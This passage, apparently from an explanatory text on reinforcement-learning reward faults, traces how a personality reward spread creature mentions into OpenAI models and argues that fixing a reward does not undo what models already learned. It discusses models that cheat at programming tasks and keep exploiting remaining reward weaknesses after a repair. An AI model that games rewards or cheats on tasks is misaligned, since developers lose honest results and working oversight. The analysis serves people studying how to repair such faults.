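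The habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI then used some of the models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit further. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

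OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

Although the goblins were harmless, the case shows that a restart removes the old reward's errors only if the starting model is free of them. Suppose a new reference policy has learned to imitate the old policy perfectly, so that it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_1/\beta)$. Training it on a flawless new reward $r_2$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp((r_1+r_2)/\beta)$, the same result as keeping the old policy as the anchor. Developers who reuse their models' answers as training data therefore have to repair the data as well as the reward. OpenAI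 could filter for words like "goblin", but filtering out fabricated proofs requires a way to recognise them.

### Prompts that the repair does not reach

The Nerdy reward's effects spread to prompts where OpenAI had never applied it, but a repair may not spread as well. In the earlier case, safety training did not carry over to agentic tasks.

The repair can improve the policy's behavior on prompts it leaves out only through the parameters they share with the prompts it includes. If the original fault arose in programming tasks and the repair uses only conversations, the policy can learn to behave well in conversation and still cheat at programming. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem if that model did not have the fault. A developer who continues training the current policy has to include the kinds of task where the fault arose, and then test the policy on other kinds.

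A policy may also keep what it learned about the old reward's weaknesses, as the models in the programming experiments did even after a better reward had suppressed their hacking. This matters if a repair fixes one weakness but leaves another, much as correcting one bias can lead a policy to exploit a different one. A model that continues training might already have learned how to find the remaining weakness, while one restarted from before the hacking would have to discover it from scratch.
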